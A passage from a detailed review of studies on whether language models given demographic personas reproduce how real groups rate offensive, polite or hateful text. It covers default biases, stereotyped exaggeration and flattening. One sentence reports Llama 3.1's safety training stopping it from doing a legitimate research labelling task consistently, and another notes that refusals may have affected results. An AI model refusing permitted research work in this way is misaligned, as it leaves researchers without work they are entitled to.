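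*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* avoids this problem by comparing models with individual ratings, three for each text. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters, and the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.19 points. On politeness, both gaps were about 0.15 points. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Gender and occupation made no significant difference. On politeness, both models were further from people who had not finished high school, but only 76 ratings came from this group.

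Even these gaps may not be entirely due to bias, because a group whose members disagree more with each other will appear further from any model's ratings. Together, the traits explained little of the distance between models and raters, and the researchers could not identify a single default persona for either model.

Occhipinti and colleagues ran a broader comparison with 23 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The models came from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, eleven were the instruction-tuned versions of those models, and the last was Qwen 3 32B, which has no public base version. The texts were 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, 3,718 work emails rated for politeness and 1,992 tweets rated for intimacy. Together they had 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

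With no group named, the alignment score s was higher for White raters than for Black raters by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones. When the researchers equalized the number of ratings per group, most of the gap in base models disappeared. The gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but all twelve still aligned more closely with White raters. A bias toward White raters is therefore well supported in the instruction-tuned models, but its size is uncertain.

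The default is weaker for harmful text than in these pooled figures. On offensiveness, the gap in instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, equivalent to moving 9% of the ratings by one point, and three of the twelve models did not show it. Across all three tasks, the models were closest to college-educated raters, but on offensiveness nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less. The models were almost equally close to men and women. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest, so instruction tuning may change whose ratings a model resembles.

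All of these results come from raters in the United States or from collections dominated by them. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) used the ratings that Davani and colleagues had collected in 21 countries. They tested four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and focused on "ghost predictions", which are labels that no human rater gave the text.

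The researchers first scored each label by how unusual it was, given the model's probabilities. They summarised each rater's scores by their quartiles, and did the same for the model's ghost predictions. They then ranked the raters by how similar their quartiles were to the model's, and counted how many members of each group were among the closest 25% of raters. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be there.

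With ghost predictions from three other datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, at about 21% to 22%. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest, at 28% to 29%. Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the training text common to all four models.

The evidence for that is weak. There were 169 young African men, so a share of 21.5% instead of 25% means about six fewer people. Chance would produce a shortfall of that size in a given group about one time in seven, and this was the lowest of ten groups. Repeating the calculation with other models adds little evidence, because the human raters are the same each time. When the ghost predictions came from the international collection itself, the pattern did not hold, and for Llama 3.1 8B the young African men had the second-highest share of the ten groups.

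### The one gap that recurs across datasets

Even studies of a single model differ on whose ratings it reproduces when no group is named. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) cites one test in which GPT-4's hate speech ratings were closest to those of Asian Americans and another, on DICES, in which they showed no clear demographic pattern. To find out which results hold more widely, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate texts from five datasets, including POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, and compared the ratings with 219,359 human labels.

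They first correlated each model's ratings with the average ratings of each group. Both models matched Black raters less well than White raters in all five datasets, and no other difference appeared in all five. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations with White and Black raters were 0.67 and 0.42 on POPQUORN, but 0.47 and 0.42 on Measuring Hate Speech. The models matched women better than men in four datasets and men better in the fifth. They matched Hispanic raters better than White raters in one dataset and worse in two others.

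Correlations with group averages also depend on how many raters each group has, so the researchers' second analysis is more informative. It predicts whether a model gives exactly the same label as an individual rater, which happened about 60% of the time. The rater's gender and ethnicity, together with the dataset, predicted very little of this, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015. (Pseudo-R² is a measure of fit that runs from 0 towards 1.)

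Alipour and colleagues then added other factors that could create a false impression of demographic bias. For example, if one group happened to rate more of the comments that everyone finds offensive, a model would match that group's ratings more often even if it had no bias toward that group. The added factors were the difficulty of the text, measured by how much its raters disagreed; the rater's sensitivity, measured by how high their label ranked among those for the same text; and the rater's agreement with others of the same gender or ethnicity. With these factors and the label itself included, the pseudo-R² rose to 0.213.

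That increase exaggerates how much the other factors explain. Sensitivity and agreement are both calculated from the label that the model has to match, so they are almost bound to predict a match. Someone who chooses an outlying label will usually disagree with both their own group and the model.

The racial gap remained in the fuller analysis. The odds of a match were 11% lower for Black raters than for otherwise similar White raters, and 12% lower for Asian raters. If a model matched 60% of White raters' labels, it would match about 57% of Black or Asian raters' labels. This three-point difference is small for any one comment, but it could matter to a platform that uses such a model on millions of comments, because the errors would follow a consistent pattern.

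### What naming a group changes

After measuring the defaults, Occhipinti and colleagues added the profiles and calculated Δs for about 268,000 text-group pairs per model. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first.

The profiles improved the alignment score of 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Mode accuracy, which doesn't reward spread-out predictions, rose more, by 0.032, so the models' top choices had moved closer to those of the groups. The base versions of Qwen 3 8B and 14B improved the most, by 0.041 and 0.044.

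Profiles helped five of the twelve instruction-tuned models, hurt five and made no difference to two, and the average effect was close to zero. Without a profile, the instruction-tuned models still scored 0.077 higher than the base models. That difference is several times what the base models gained from profiles, so the results give no reason to prefer a base model.

Larger models matched human ratings more closely but made no better use of profiles. Among instruction-tuned models, the correlation between size (on a logarithmic scale) and alignment was 0.85. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the conditioning effect Δs was 0.016. The equation that splits a rating into a baseline, a group deviation and an individual residual helps to explain this. A model that estimates the baseline more accurately improves its score for every group, even if it estimates the group deviations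 no better. However, the largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and the proprietary models in the other studies date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might respond differently.

Over the three tasks, profiles brought the instruction-tuned models slightly closer to White raters and to men, and moved them away from women, Asian raters and especially Black raters, for whom Δs was −0.033. The losses were concentrated on offensiveness:

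| Profile | Δs on offensiveness, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.035 |
| Black | −0.074 |
| Black woman | −0.087 |

A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one point further from those of real Black raters. None of these profiles reduced agreement with real raters on politeness, and only the Black profile reliably reduced it on intimacy, by 0.018. In base models, the profiles improved agreement for nearly every group on all three tasks.

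One model accounts for much of the average loss on offensiveness. Profiles lowered the alignment of the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 14B by 0.080, while the average loss was 0.011 across all twelve models and about 0.005 across the other eleven. The losses for Black raters are more general. Occhipinti and colleagues recalculated the effects many times with random selections of models and human raters, and the 95% interval for Black women on offensiveness ran from −0.132 to −0.051. The results also held when the prompt used an interview form instead of the "you are" wording. Δs in instruction-tuned models fell by a further 0.020 on average and was negative for all sixteen groups.

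### Exaggerated and invented differences

A faithful profile would change a model's average rating by the group's real deviation. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the two on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step of the five-point scale is 0.25. The results for offensiveness were:

| Group | Real deviation | Change in instruction-tuned models | Change in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
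| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |

Black raters find the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by about 1.5 times the real difference. Women rate almost exactly at the average, yet the woman profile raised the ratings by 0.039, or about a sixth of a point on the five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, with the models' ratings reflecting an expectation that the named group takes offence easily rather than how its members actually rate.

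That explanation fits gender better than race. Some of the change may also have little to do with the particular group, since any profile might push a model's ratings up or down. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes such a general push and leaves only the difference between the groups. Using the averages that Occhipinti and colleagues report, the differences come out as follows:

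| Task | Comparison | Human raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Woman minus man | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
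| Politeness | Woman minus man | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy | Woman minus man | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The models have evidently learned something about how these groups differ. On offensiveness, base models reproduce the average difference between Black and White raters almost exactly, while instruction-tuned models exaggerate it. On intimacy, the instruction-tuned models come very close to the real difference. On politeness, Black raters find the emails slightly more polite than White raters do, but the profiles produce the opposite with both kinds of model.

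A researcher can't tell from the models' answers alone which of these differences are accurate, and needs real ratings from each group to check. Matching the average difference between two groups is also a weak test, because a model could get the average right while assigning the difference to the wrong comments.

### Why the starting level matters

The exaggeration alone doesn't explain the losses in alignment. The Black profile overshoots the real deviation by only 0.028, yet it lowers alignment by 0.074. If the unconditioned models had rated offensiveness at the average human level, the profile would have brought them closer to the Black raters' average, from 0.052 below it to 0.028 above it.

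The instruction-tuned models' ratings must therefore have been too high before the profile was added. Suppose that Black raters give a set of comments an average of 2.1 on the five-point scale and an unconditioned model gives them 2.3. Adding the Black profile raises the model's rating by 0.32 points (equivalent to 0.080) to 2.62, so its error grows from 0.20 to 0.52. If the model's rating had started at 1.8, the same increase would have brought it to 2.12 and almost eliminated the error.

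The size of the losses supports this explanation, because it suggests that almost all of the change moved the model's ratings away from the group's. When a model's ratings are already above a group's, raising them lowers s by the same amount. For Black raters, the profile raised the ratings by 0.080 and lowered s by 0.074. For women, it raised the ratings by 0.039 and lowered s by 0.035.

Across the models and profiles, the change in the offensiveness rating had a correlation of −0.93 with the change in alignment (Δs), so the more a profile raised the ratings, the more alignment fell. Base models also rated the comments as too offensive at first, but most profiles lowered their ratings closer to the human level. Their alignment gains on offensiveness therefore don't necessarily show that they simulate the groups well.

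The pattern reversed for politeness. The unconditioned models rated the emails 0.38 on average, below the human average of 0.58, so raising the ratings usually helped, and the correlation with Δs was +0.75. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real deviation. A profile can evidently improve a model's score for a group by correcting an error that affects every group.

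One way to check for this would be to also compare the model's ratings under each profile with those of groups the profile doesn't name. If the Asian profile improved a model's match with White raters as much as with Asian raters, the gain would not come from simulating Asian raters.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with full demographic profiles and with placebo profiles that stated a height, a star sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoyed. Demographic profiles changed the offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o and 0.16 for Claude, and the politeness ratings by 0.25 and 0.21. The placebo details had no notable effects of their own, and the researchers concluded that the models respond more to demographic information than to irrelevant details. But these figures measure only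 how far the ratings moved, not whether they moved closer to those of the people described.

### Why earlier tests gave mixed results

The distinction between the general level and the differences between groups also helps explain older results. Hu and Collier tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, on 600 ratings sampled from each of four datasets. Their profiles included attitudes and past experiences where the datasets recorded them. They report modest but statistically significant improvements, which vary with the score used.

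On the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, profiles reduced the average error by a sizeable 0.22 points on the five-point scale. But the share of variation in human ratings explained by the models' ratings fell by 0.01. The regression used to calculate that share corrects for any constant excess in a model's ratings, so raising or lowering them all by the same amount cannot affect it. The profiles seem to have brought the models' average rating closer to the human average without helping the models predict who would give which rating.

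Much of the improvement also came from models that had done badly without a profile. On a set of tweets rated for toxicity, a profile cut Llama 2 70B's average error from 1.70 points to 0.91 and raised the share of variation it explained from 17% to 40%. For the other five models, that share rose or fell by at most four percentage points. Llama 2 70B was the only base model of the six, which fits the later finding that base models benefit more from profiles. GPT-4 was the most accurate model on these tweets, and profiles raised its error slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74.

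Hu and Collier also found that profiles helped most with texts on which raters often disagreed, but only by a little. In a separate test with survey questions, the models' accuracy rose steadily as profiles revealed more about people's answers. The best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. The models could use relevant information when they had it, but profiles contain little about how people rate text.

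Sun and colleagues also had mixed results when they named a group. Naming Asian raters improved the offensiveness ratings of GPT-3.5 and FLAN-UL2. Naming Black raters improved those of GPT-3.5 but made no difference to GPT-4, and it increased both models' errors on politeness. Their score combines errors in the overall level of the ratings with errors specific to the group, so we would expect mixed results if the models started from different levels. Refusals may also have affected the results.

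A study of sexism suggests that longer demographic profiles do not solve the problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) used 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. They estimated that the raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region accounted for about 8% of the variation in the labels, and that the tweets themselves accounted for most of the rest. Hu and Collier found a lower figure, 3%, for offensiveness in POPQUORN, but the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the sexism analysis gave extra weight to rare combinations of traits.

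Mohammadi and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B 56 versions of profiles that combined all five traits. The profiles often did no better than a plain prompt and sometimes did worse. Demographics explained so little of the variation that even a perfect simulation of the groups could have improved only slightly on a plain prompt.

### Varied and repeatable ratings

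The most favourable results come from *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2025), which used short descriptions of imaginary individuals instead of demographic categories. One described a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who often holds Sunday barbecues and enjoys discussing local issues with her neighbours. The researchers gave 1,000 of these personas to each of two small instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, and had the models label 571 posts as toxic or not. They also hoped to include Llama 3.1, but its safety training kept it from doing the task consistently.

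For comparison, the researchers ran each model 1,000 times without a persona. Agreement with the human majority label varied much more between personas than between these plain runs. When the researchers took 90 personas with low, medium or high agreement and ran each one another 30 times, their ranking by agreement stayed almost the same. A persona therefore consistently affects a model's labels, beyond the randomness of its answers.

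These results show that personas add variety, but not that it resembles the variety among people. Each persona's score measures only its agreement with the human majority, and no real person corresponds to the Auckland retiree. The two models also responded to character traits in opposite ways. With Mistral, personas described as competitive or opposed to something agreed least with the majority, while with Qwen, critical and sceptical personas agreed most.

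A second experiment does allow a comparison with real groups. The researchers took personas with no stated race or politics, such as a hotel receptionist who hates fake news, and inserted the word "black" or "conservative". Earlier work by Maarten Sap and colleagues had found that conservative raters judged anti-Black posts less toxic, and posts in African American English more toxic, than other raters did. The models' average ratings on a five-point scale were:

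| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Qwen2 7B | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral 7B | 4.51 | 4.58 |
| African American English | Qwen2 7B | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral 7B | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Three of the four differences are in the expected direction, but all four are smaller than a tenth of a point, and only the effects for Qwen on anti-Black posts are statistically significant.

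Some individual posts showed much larger differences. Qwen's Black personas rated a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur 2.31 points less toxic than its conservative personas did, and a post mocking the only Black resident of a town in Idaho 1.09 points more toxic. Sap and colleagues had observed a similar split among human raters over posts containing the slur. Fröhling and colleagues chose these examples because the differences were the largest, so they are not typical. Still, the same word in the profile lowered or raised the rating depending on the post, so a general tendency to find everything more offensive cannot explain both results.

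In a 2024 version of the paper, Fröhling and colleagues combined the labels of up to 100 personas by majority vote. Adding personas did not improve agreement with the human majority. Agreement fluctuated at first, then stabilized at around 25 personas for Qwen and 50 for Mistral.

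## Do simulated raters react as real ones do when their own group is attacked?

Real raters often judge a comment differently when it attacks their own group, though not always more harshly. Simulated raters have mostly failed to reproduce these differences. But the studies used small or older models, and one of the main tests measures how much a group agrees with raters outside it, which can fall whether the group becomes stricter or more lenient.

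### How real raters react

These reactions barely change a group's overall average rating. If one comment in twenty attacks a group, and its members rate those comments one point higher than other raters do but rate all other comments the same, the group's overall average is only 0.05 points higher. A simulated rater that missed the reaction completely would do only slightly worse on an overall measure of accuracy.

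In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested whether real raters react differently when a comment targets their own group. They used the Measuring Hate Speech data, which record the groups each comment targets, and estimated how strictly each rater judged comments about Black people and comments about white people, after allowing for how hateful the comments were. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 59%. For the median white rater the figure was 0.97, so the target made almost no difference.

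Individuals in both groups varied widely, and traits other than race also mattered. Liberal, non-religious, female and queer raters reacted more strongly to comments about Black people than conservative, Christian, male and straight raters did. Ratings also depend on beliefs that demographic profiles don't record. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that raters who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs considered anti-Black posts less offensive.

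Most datasets contain few raters from the group under attack. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) deliberately recruited such raters. They had separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group label the same comments, many of which mentioned these groups. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to their identity-related labels.

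The broadest comparison comes from Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. They used 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to 39,565 posts in the Measuring Hate Speech data. The records cover ten attributes, of which five (age, gender, race, religion and sexuality) describe both the raters and the targets. For each group, the researchers took the posts that attacked it and compared its members' labels with everyone else's. They summarised the differences with two numbers:

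I = (o − u) / (o + u)  and  P = (o + u) / n

Here n is the number of comparisons between a member's label and an outsider's, o is the number in which the member saw more hate, and u is the number in which the member saw less. The intensity I gives the direction of the disagreement, and the prevalence P gives how often they disagree. If members saw more hate in 15 of 100 comparisons and less in 5, I would be 0.5 and P would be 0.2.

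Of 29 groups, 16 differed significantly from outsiders in how they rated attacks on their own group. Ten saw more hate and six saw less. Most intensities, which measure the difference between members and outsiders, lay between −0.25 and 0.25. An intensity of 0.25 means that members see more hate in five of every eight disagreements with outsiders. Transgender raters, older people and Mormons showed larger differences. A model that made every simulated rater more sensitive to attacks on their own group would therefore often be wrong.

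### A simulated copy of 136,000 labels

Giorgi and colleagues next had a model label the same posts as if it were each real rater. The prompt listed the rater's gender, sexuality, race, religion, education, income, ideology and age, and the model answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the post contained hate speech. The researchers tried four small models and chose Solar 10.7B for the main analysis, partly because the profiles changed its labels the most. Even so, on 11,810 posts on which the human raters had disagreed, Solar's labels with and without a profile agreed at a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.88 for Llama 3 8B.

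The researchers then examined 1,950 combinations of a rater's attribute and a target's attribute, such as atheists rating attacks on Muslims. Human raters with the rater attribute gave significantly different ratings from those without it in 900 combinations (46%). Solar's simulated raters did so in only 65 (3%).

In the 36 combinations where people and simulated raters both showed a significant difference, the human and simulated intensities had a correlation of −0.105, so the direction of a simulated reaction barely predicted the direction of the real one. The other three models did no better, with correlations between −0.137 and 0.108. The correlation for prevalence was higher, at 0.491, so simulated raters tended to disagree more often where people did, though not in the same direction.

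Real and simulated reactions matched in one case. Men saw more hate than other raters did in posts about gay people, with intensities of 0.74 for real men and 0.89 for simulated men. Solar also produced strong reactions that followed stereotypes. For posts attacking men, its gay and bisexual raters saw more hate than its other raters did, and its straight raters saw less, with intensities of about 0.9 in each direction.

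The figure of 900 probably overstates the number of real group reactions. The method compares each member's label with every outsider's label on the same post. A post with 200 raters, 20 of them from the group, contributes 3,600 comparisons, while a post with four raters contributes at most four. The 70 heavily rated reference comments therefore dominate the intensities. The significance tests also treat each person's labels, about 17 on average, as independent, so one unusually harsh member can make a small group look harsh. Simulated raters have no such quirks, which may account for part of the gap between 900 and 65. The near-zero correlation is better evidence that the simulation failed, although 36 combinations are too few to rule out a weak positive relationship.

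Giorgi and colleagues separately tested how human raters react to attacks on their own group, but their results for simulated raters pool all combinations of rater and target.

### Models also react to the target with no group named

Even without a profile, a model can judge attacks on some groups more strictly than attacks on others. *Rating the Raters* compared nine models without profiles, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human raters on 5,990 comments. All nine labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general strictness and the human ratings would predict. Most labelled comments about gay people as hateful less readily than predicted. The more capable models also tended to label comments about Black people as hateful less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones tended to do so more readily. The difference from the prediction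 was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group.

The ratings a model gives without a profile can therefore be higher or lower depending on the group being attacked. For offensiveness, this starting level explained many of the gains and losses from adding profiles. To tell whether a profile reproduces a group's reaction to attacks, researchers also need the model's ratings of the same attacks without a profile.

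### Three tests of simulated reactions

The most direct tests are in Piot and Parapar's *From Self to Other* (2026). They told three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B) to "adopt the identity" of a group and decide whether a comment was hate speech. The comments again came from Measuring Hate Speech.

The first test is whether simulated groups disagree with each other as much as real ones do. Piot and Parapar calculated kappa between the majority votes of two groups of people, and between a model's labels under the two corresponding identities.

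| Groups | Comments | Real raters | Llama 3.1 | Nemo | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

Llama and Qwen produced far more disagreement between groups than exists among real raters. Llama's simulated Christians and atheists agreed no more often than chance. Nemo came close to the human level of disagreement for every pair except liberals and conservatives.

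Nemo's success is misleading, however. In a later test on larger sets of comments, Piot and Parapar compared each simulated group's labels with the majority vote of the opposite real group. Nemo's simulated men and women agreed with each other, but they matched real people no better than chance, with kappas all slightly below zero. This is strange because without a profile Nemo had reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.71 with human labels on the comments in the table. The profiles may have made its labels much worse, but a technical fault, such as pairing answers with the wrong comments, could produce the same pattern. Qwen's agreement with real people was also close to chance, and below it when no group was named. The results for both models deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

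The human figures also need careful interpretation. Piot and Parapar removed every "unsure" label, which probably raises agreement because it discards some of the doubt that borderline comments cause. They also required at least two raters from each group. Few ordinary comments have two gay raters or two conservative ones, so the reference comments, which many people rated, probably make up most of the two smallest sets. A majority vote of many people is much more stable than a vote of two or three, which may be why liberals and conservatives appear to agree more than men and women do.

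With about 100 comments, a kappa near 0.2 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Nemo's 0.884 for straight and gay raters is therefore indistinguishable from the human 0.863, but its 0.328 for liberals and conservatives is clearly too low. Piot and Parapar checked the two smallest sets by repeatedly drawing half of the comments, and the average kappa hardly changed. This is expected because every draw came from the same comments, so the check doesn't show that 100 new comments would give the same result.

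### Agreement with outsiders is not sensitivity

The second test measures what Piot and Parapar call in-group sensitivity. They calculated each group's agreement (kappa) with the majority of all other human raters on comments that attacked the group, then subtracted its kappa on the remaining comments.

| Group | Real raters | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.148 | −0.062 |
| Women | −0.156 | +0.001 |
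| White | −0.205 | +0.086 |
| Black | +0.195 | +0.080 |
| Christian | −0.253 | −0.011 |
| Atheist | −0.383 | −0.139 |
| Straight | −0.733 | −0.089 |
| Gay | +0.207 | +0.329 |

Black and gay raters agreed with outsiders more when their own group was the target, and raters from the other groups agreed less. Llama's changes went in the same direction as the human ones for six of the eight groups, but several were tiny, and random directions would match at least six groups 14% of the time. The figures for straight people and atheists are based on only 16 and 38 attacks, respectively. Nemo and Qwen agreed with people at close to chance level on both kinds of comment, so the change from one kind to the other means little.

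Even a perfect match would not show that simulated raters react as people do, because kappa doesn't measure the direction of a disagreement. Suppose a group's kappa with outsiders is 0.80 on ordinary comments, and outsiders call 40 of 100 attacks on the group hateful. If the group's members flag the same 40 and 20 more, kappa is 0.62 and their "sensitivity", the change in kappa, is −0.18. If they flag only 20 of the 40, kappa is 0.55 and the change is −0.25. Both scores are negative, although the members are much stricter than outsiders in the first case and much more lenient in the second. If they flagged exactly the same 40, they would score +0.20 despite being no more sensitive than outsiders.

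The drop of 0.156 for women could therefore mean that they saw either more or less hate in attacks on women than others did. A better test would compare the share of attacks that each group flags, as Giorgi and colleagues' intensity measure effectively does, and check whether simulated members of the attacked group differ from outsiders in the same direction as real members do.

### Predicting another group's reaction

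In the third test, the model adopts one identity and predicts how another group would judge the comment. This is known as vicarious prediction. Piot and Parapar compared the predictions with the other group's real majority vote, and used the label that the model gave from its own adopted identity as the baseline. For Llama, the predictions were more accurate than the baseline in nine of ten cases:

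| Adopted identity and group to predict | Kappa, own judgement | Kappa, prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man predicting women | 0.173 | 0.441 |
| Woman predicting men | 0.033 | 0.425 |
| White predicting Black | 0.168 | 0.466 |
| Black predicting White | 0.218 | 0.473 |
| Christian predicting atheists | 0.004 | 0.387 |
| Atheist predicting Christians | 0.081 | 0.399 |
| Liberal predicting conservatives | 0.502 | 0.509 |
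| Conservative predicting liberals | 0.169 | 0.462 |
| Straight predicting gay | 0.492 | 0.462 |
| Gay predicting straight | 0.344 | 0.434 |

The baseline is easy to beat because there is little reason to expect a simulated man's own judgement to match women's. A plain question with no identity would be a harder baseline. Llama without a profile reached a kappa of 0.50 to 0.73 with human labels on the comments from the first test. Those were different comments, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that asking for a prediction only restored some of the accuracy that role-play had removed.

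Llama's kappa with the majority of the group it was predicting rose by 0.23 on average over the ten cases, and its kappa with the majority of all raters rose by 0.19. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging hate speech better in general, rather than from predicting that group better.

The advantage also disappeared when Piot and Parapar repeated the tests for men and women with the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Asking for a prediction made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. The larger model's simulated men and women agreed with each other much more than real ones did (a kappa of 0.898, compared with 0.649), so it missed much of the real disagreement that the smaller model exaggerated.

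Longer descriptions of the identity had a similar effect on the 8-billion model. A prompt that described the identity as central to the rater's lived experience raised the kappa between simulated men and women from 0.258 to 0.579, fairly close to the human level. Adding a life story of encounters with demeaning language raised it to 0.937. With that life story, simulated men predicted women less accurately than the baseline by 0.191, and simulated women predicted men less accurately by 0.325.

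Piot and Parapar recommend vicarious prompts partly because the two sets of predictions agreed with each other about as much as real groups do, or more. But people can agree on a mistaken view of a third group. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) found that Democrats and Independents largely agreed on what would offend Republicans, but neither group's predictions matched Republicans' own answers well.

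Weerasooriya and colleagues also tested how well GPT-3.5 predicts human ratings of YouTube comments about American cable news. They asked it to answer as a registered Democrat, Republican or Independent and judge whether a comment was offensive to a member of another party. Its answers agreed more with the majority verdict of nine older automatic filters than with the human raters. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because they asked GPT-3.5 about the "intent" of the text, while the human raters estimated how offensive the other party would find it.

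### Do richer profiles reduce the errors?

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether a simulated member of the target group recognises hate better than a simulated outsider. They used 1,200 statements about Black people, Mexicans, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and women from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text about minorities. For statements about Muslims, for example, the insider was a Muslim and the outsider a Catholic.

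The short profile was a single phrase, such as "You are Muslim and a data annotator." For the enriched version, the model took keywords from the statement, retrieved related Wikipedia articles and wrote a detailed character with beliefs and experiences. The averages over the six groups for Gemini 2.0 Flash, calculated from the published results, are:

| Profile | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
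|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7% |
| Short, insider | 59% | 4% |
| Short, outsider | 64% | 4% |
| Enriched, insider | 42% | 8% |
| Enriched, outsider | 46% | 9% |

With short profiles, insiders missed less hate than outsiders on average. But for all six groups, Gemini's F1 score, which reflects both missed hate and false alarms, was higher with no profile than with a short one. Enriching the insider profiles reduced the share of hate missed for every group except Muslims, but increased false alarms for all six. The enriched insiders had a higher F1 score than Gemini with no profile for four groups. Gajewska and colleagues also tried enriched profiles with GPT-4.1 mini, which still missed 59% of the hate as an insider and 61% as an outsider.

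The gain in Gemini doesn't seem to come from sharing the target's identity. Enrichment cut the share of hate missed by 17 percentage points for both insiders and outsiders. The Wikipedia material may have helped both to recognise veiled insults, but the study had no plain prompt with the same material to test this. The labels that counted as correct came from general crowd workers, so the results can't show whether a simulated Muslim reacts as Muslims do.

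When the model writes a new character for each statement, it can also determine the answer in advance. For a post arguing that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, the model invented Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small town who supports stricter border controls. Her opinion of the post follows from views the model had just made up for her, without input from any Catholic rater.

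## Do simulated raters flatten or misportray the groups they stand for?

A character like Mrs. Ainsworth can misrepresent Catholics in two ways. She may hold the opinions that outsiders expect of Catholics (misportrayal), and if every simulated Catholic resembles her, the group loses its real variety of opinion (flattening). Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argued that both problems follow from the way language models learn.

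There is strong evidence that language models flatten groups, although most of it comes from surveys and open-ended questions. The flattening seems to come more from instruction tuning than from the training on online text that the researchers blame. Few studies have tested whether models misportray groups when rating harmful text.

### The argument from training

People seldom state their race or gender when they write online, and collections of web text rarely record it. A passage that mentions "the Asian person" may well come from someone who isn't Asian. Models learn from such passages, so a prompt that names a group may produce what outsiders write about it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect this to affect groups that outsiders discuss more than members do, such as non-binary people and possibly white people, who rarely mention their own race although other people mention it.

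The researchers argue that language models flatten groups because of how they are trained. Models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss function that penalises them for giving a low probability to the word that came next in the training text. The researchers argue that this rewards the likeliest answer and discourages a wide range of acceptable ones. A model would then describe women in general and miss, for example, how Black women's experiences differ from White women's.

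They limit both claims to models trained to maximise the likelihood of online text and make no claim about other methods, such as pretraining with human feedback or training on data that link each text to its author's identity.

### Members, outsiders and four models

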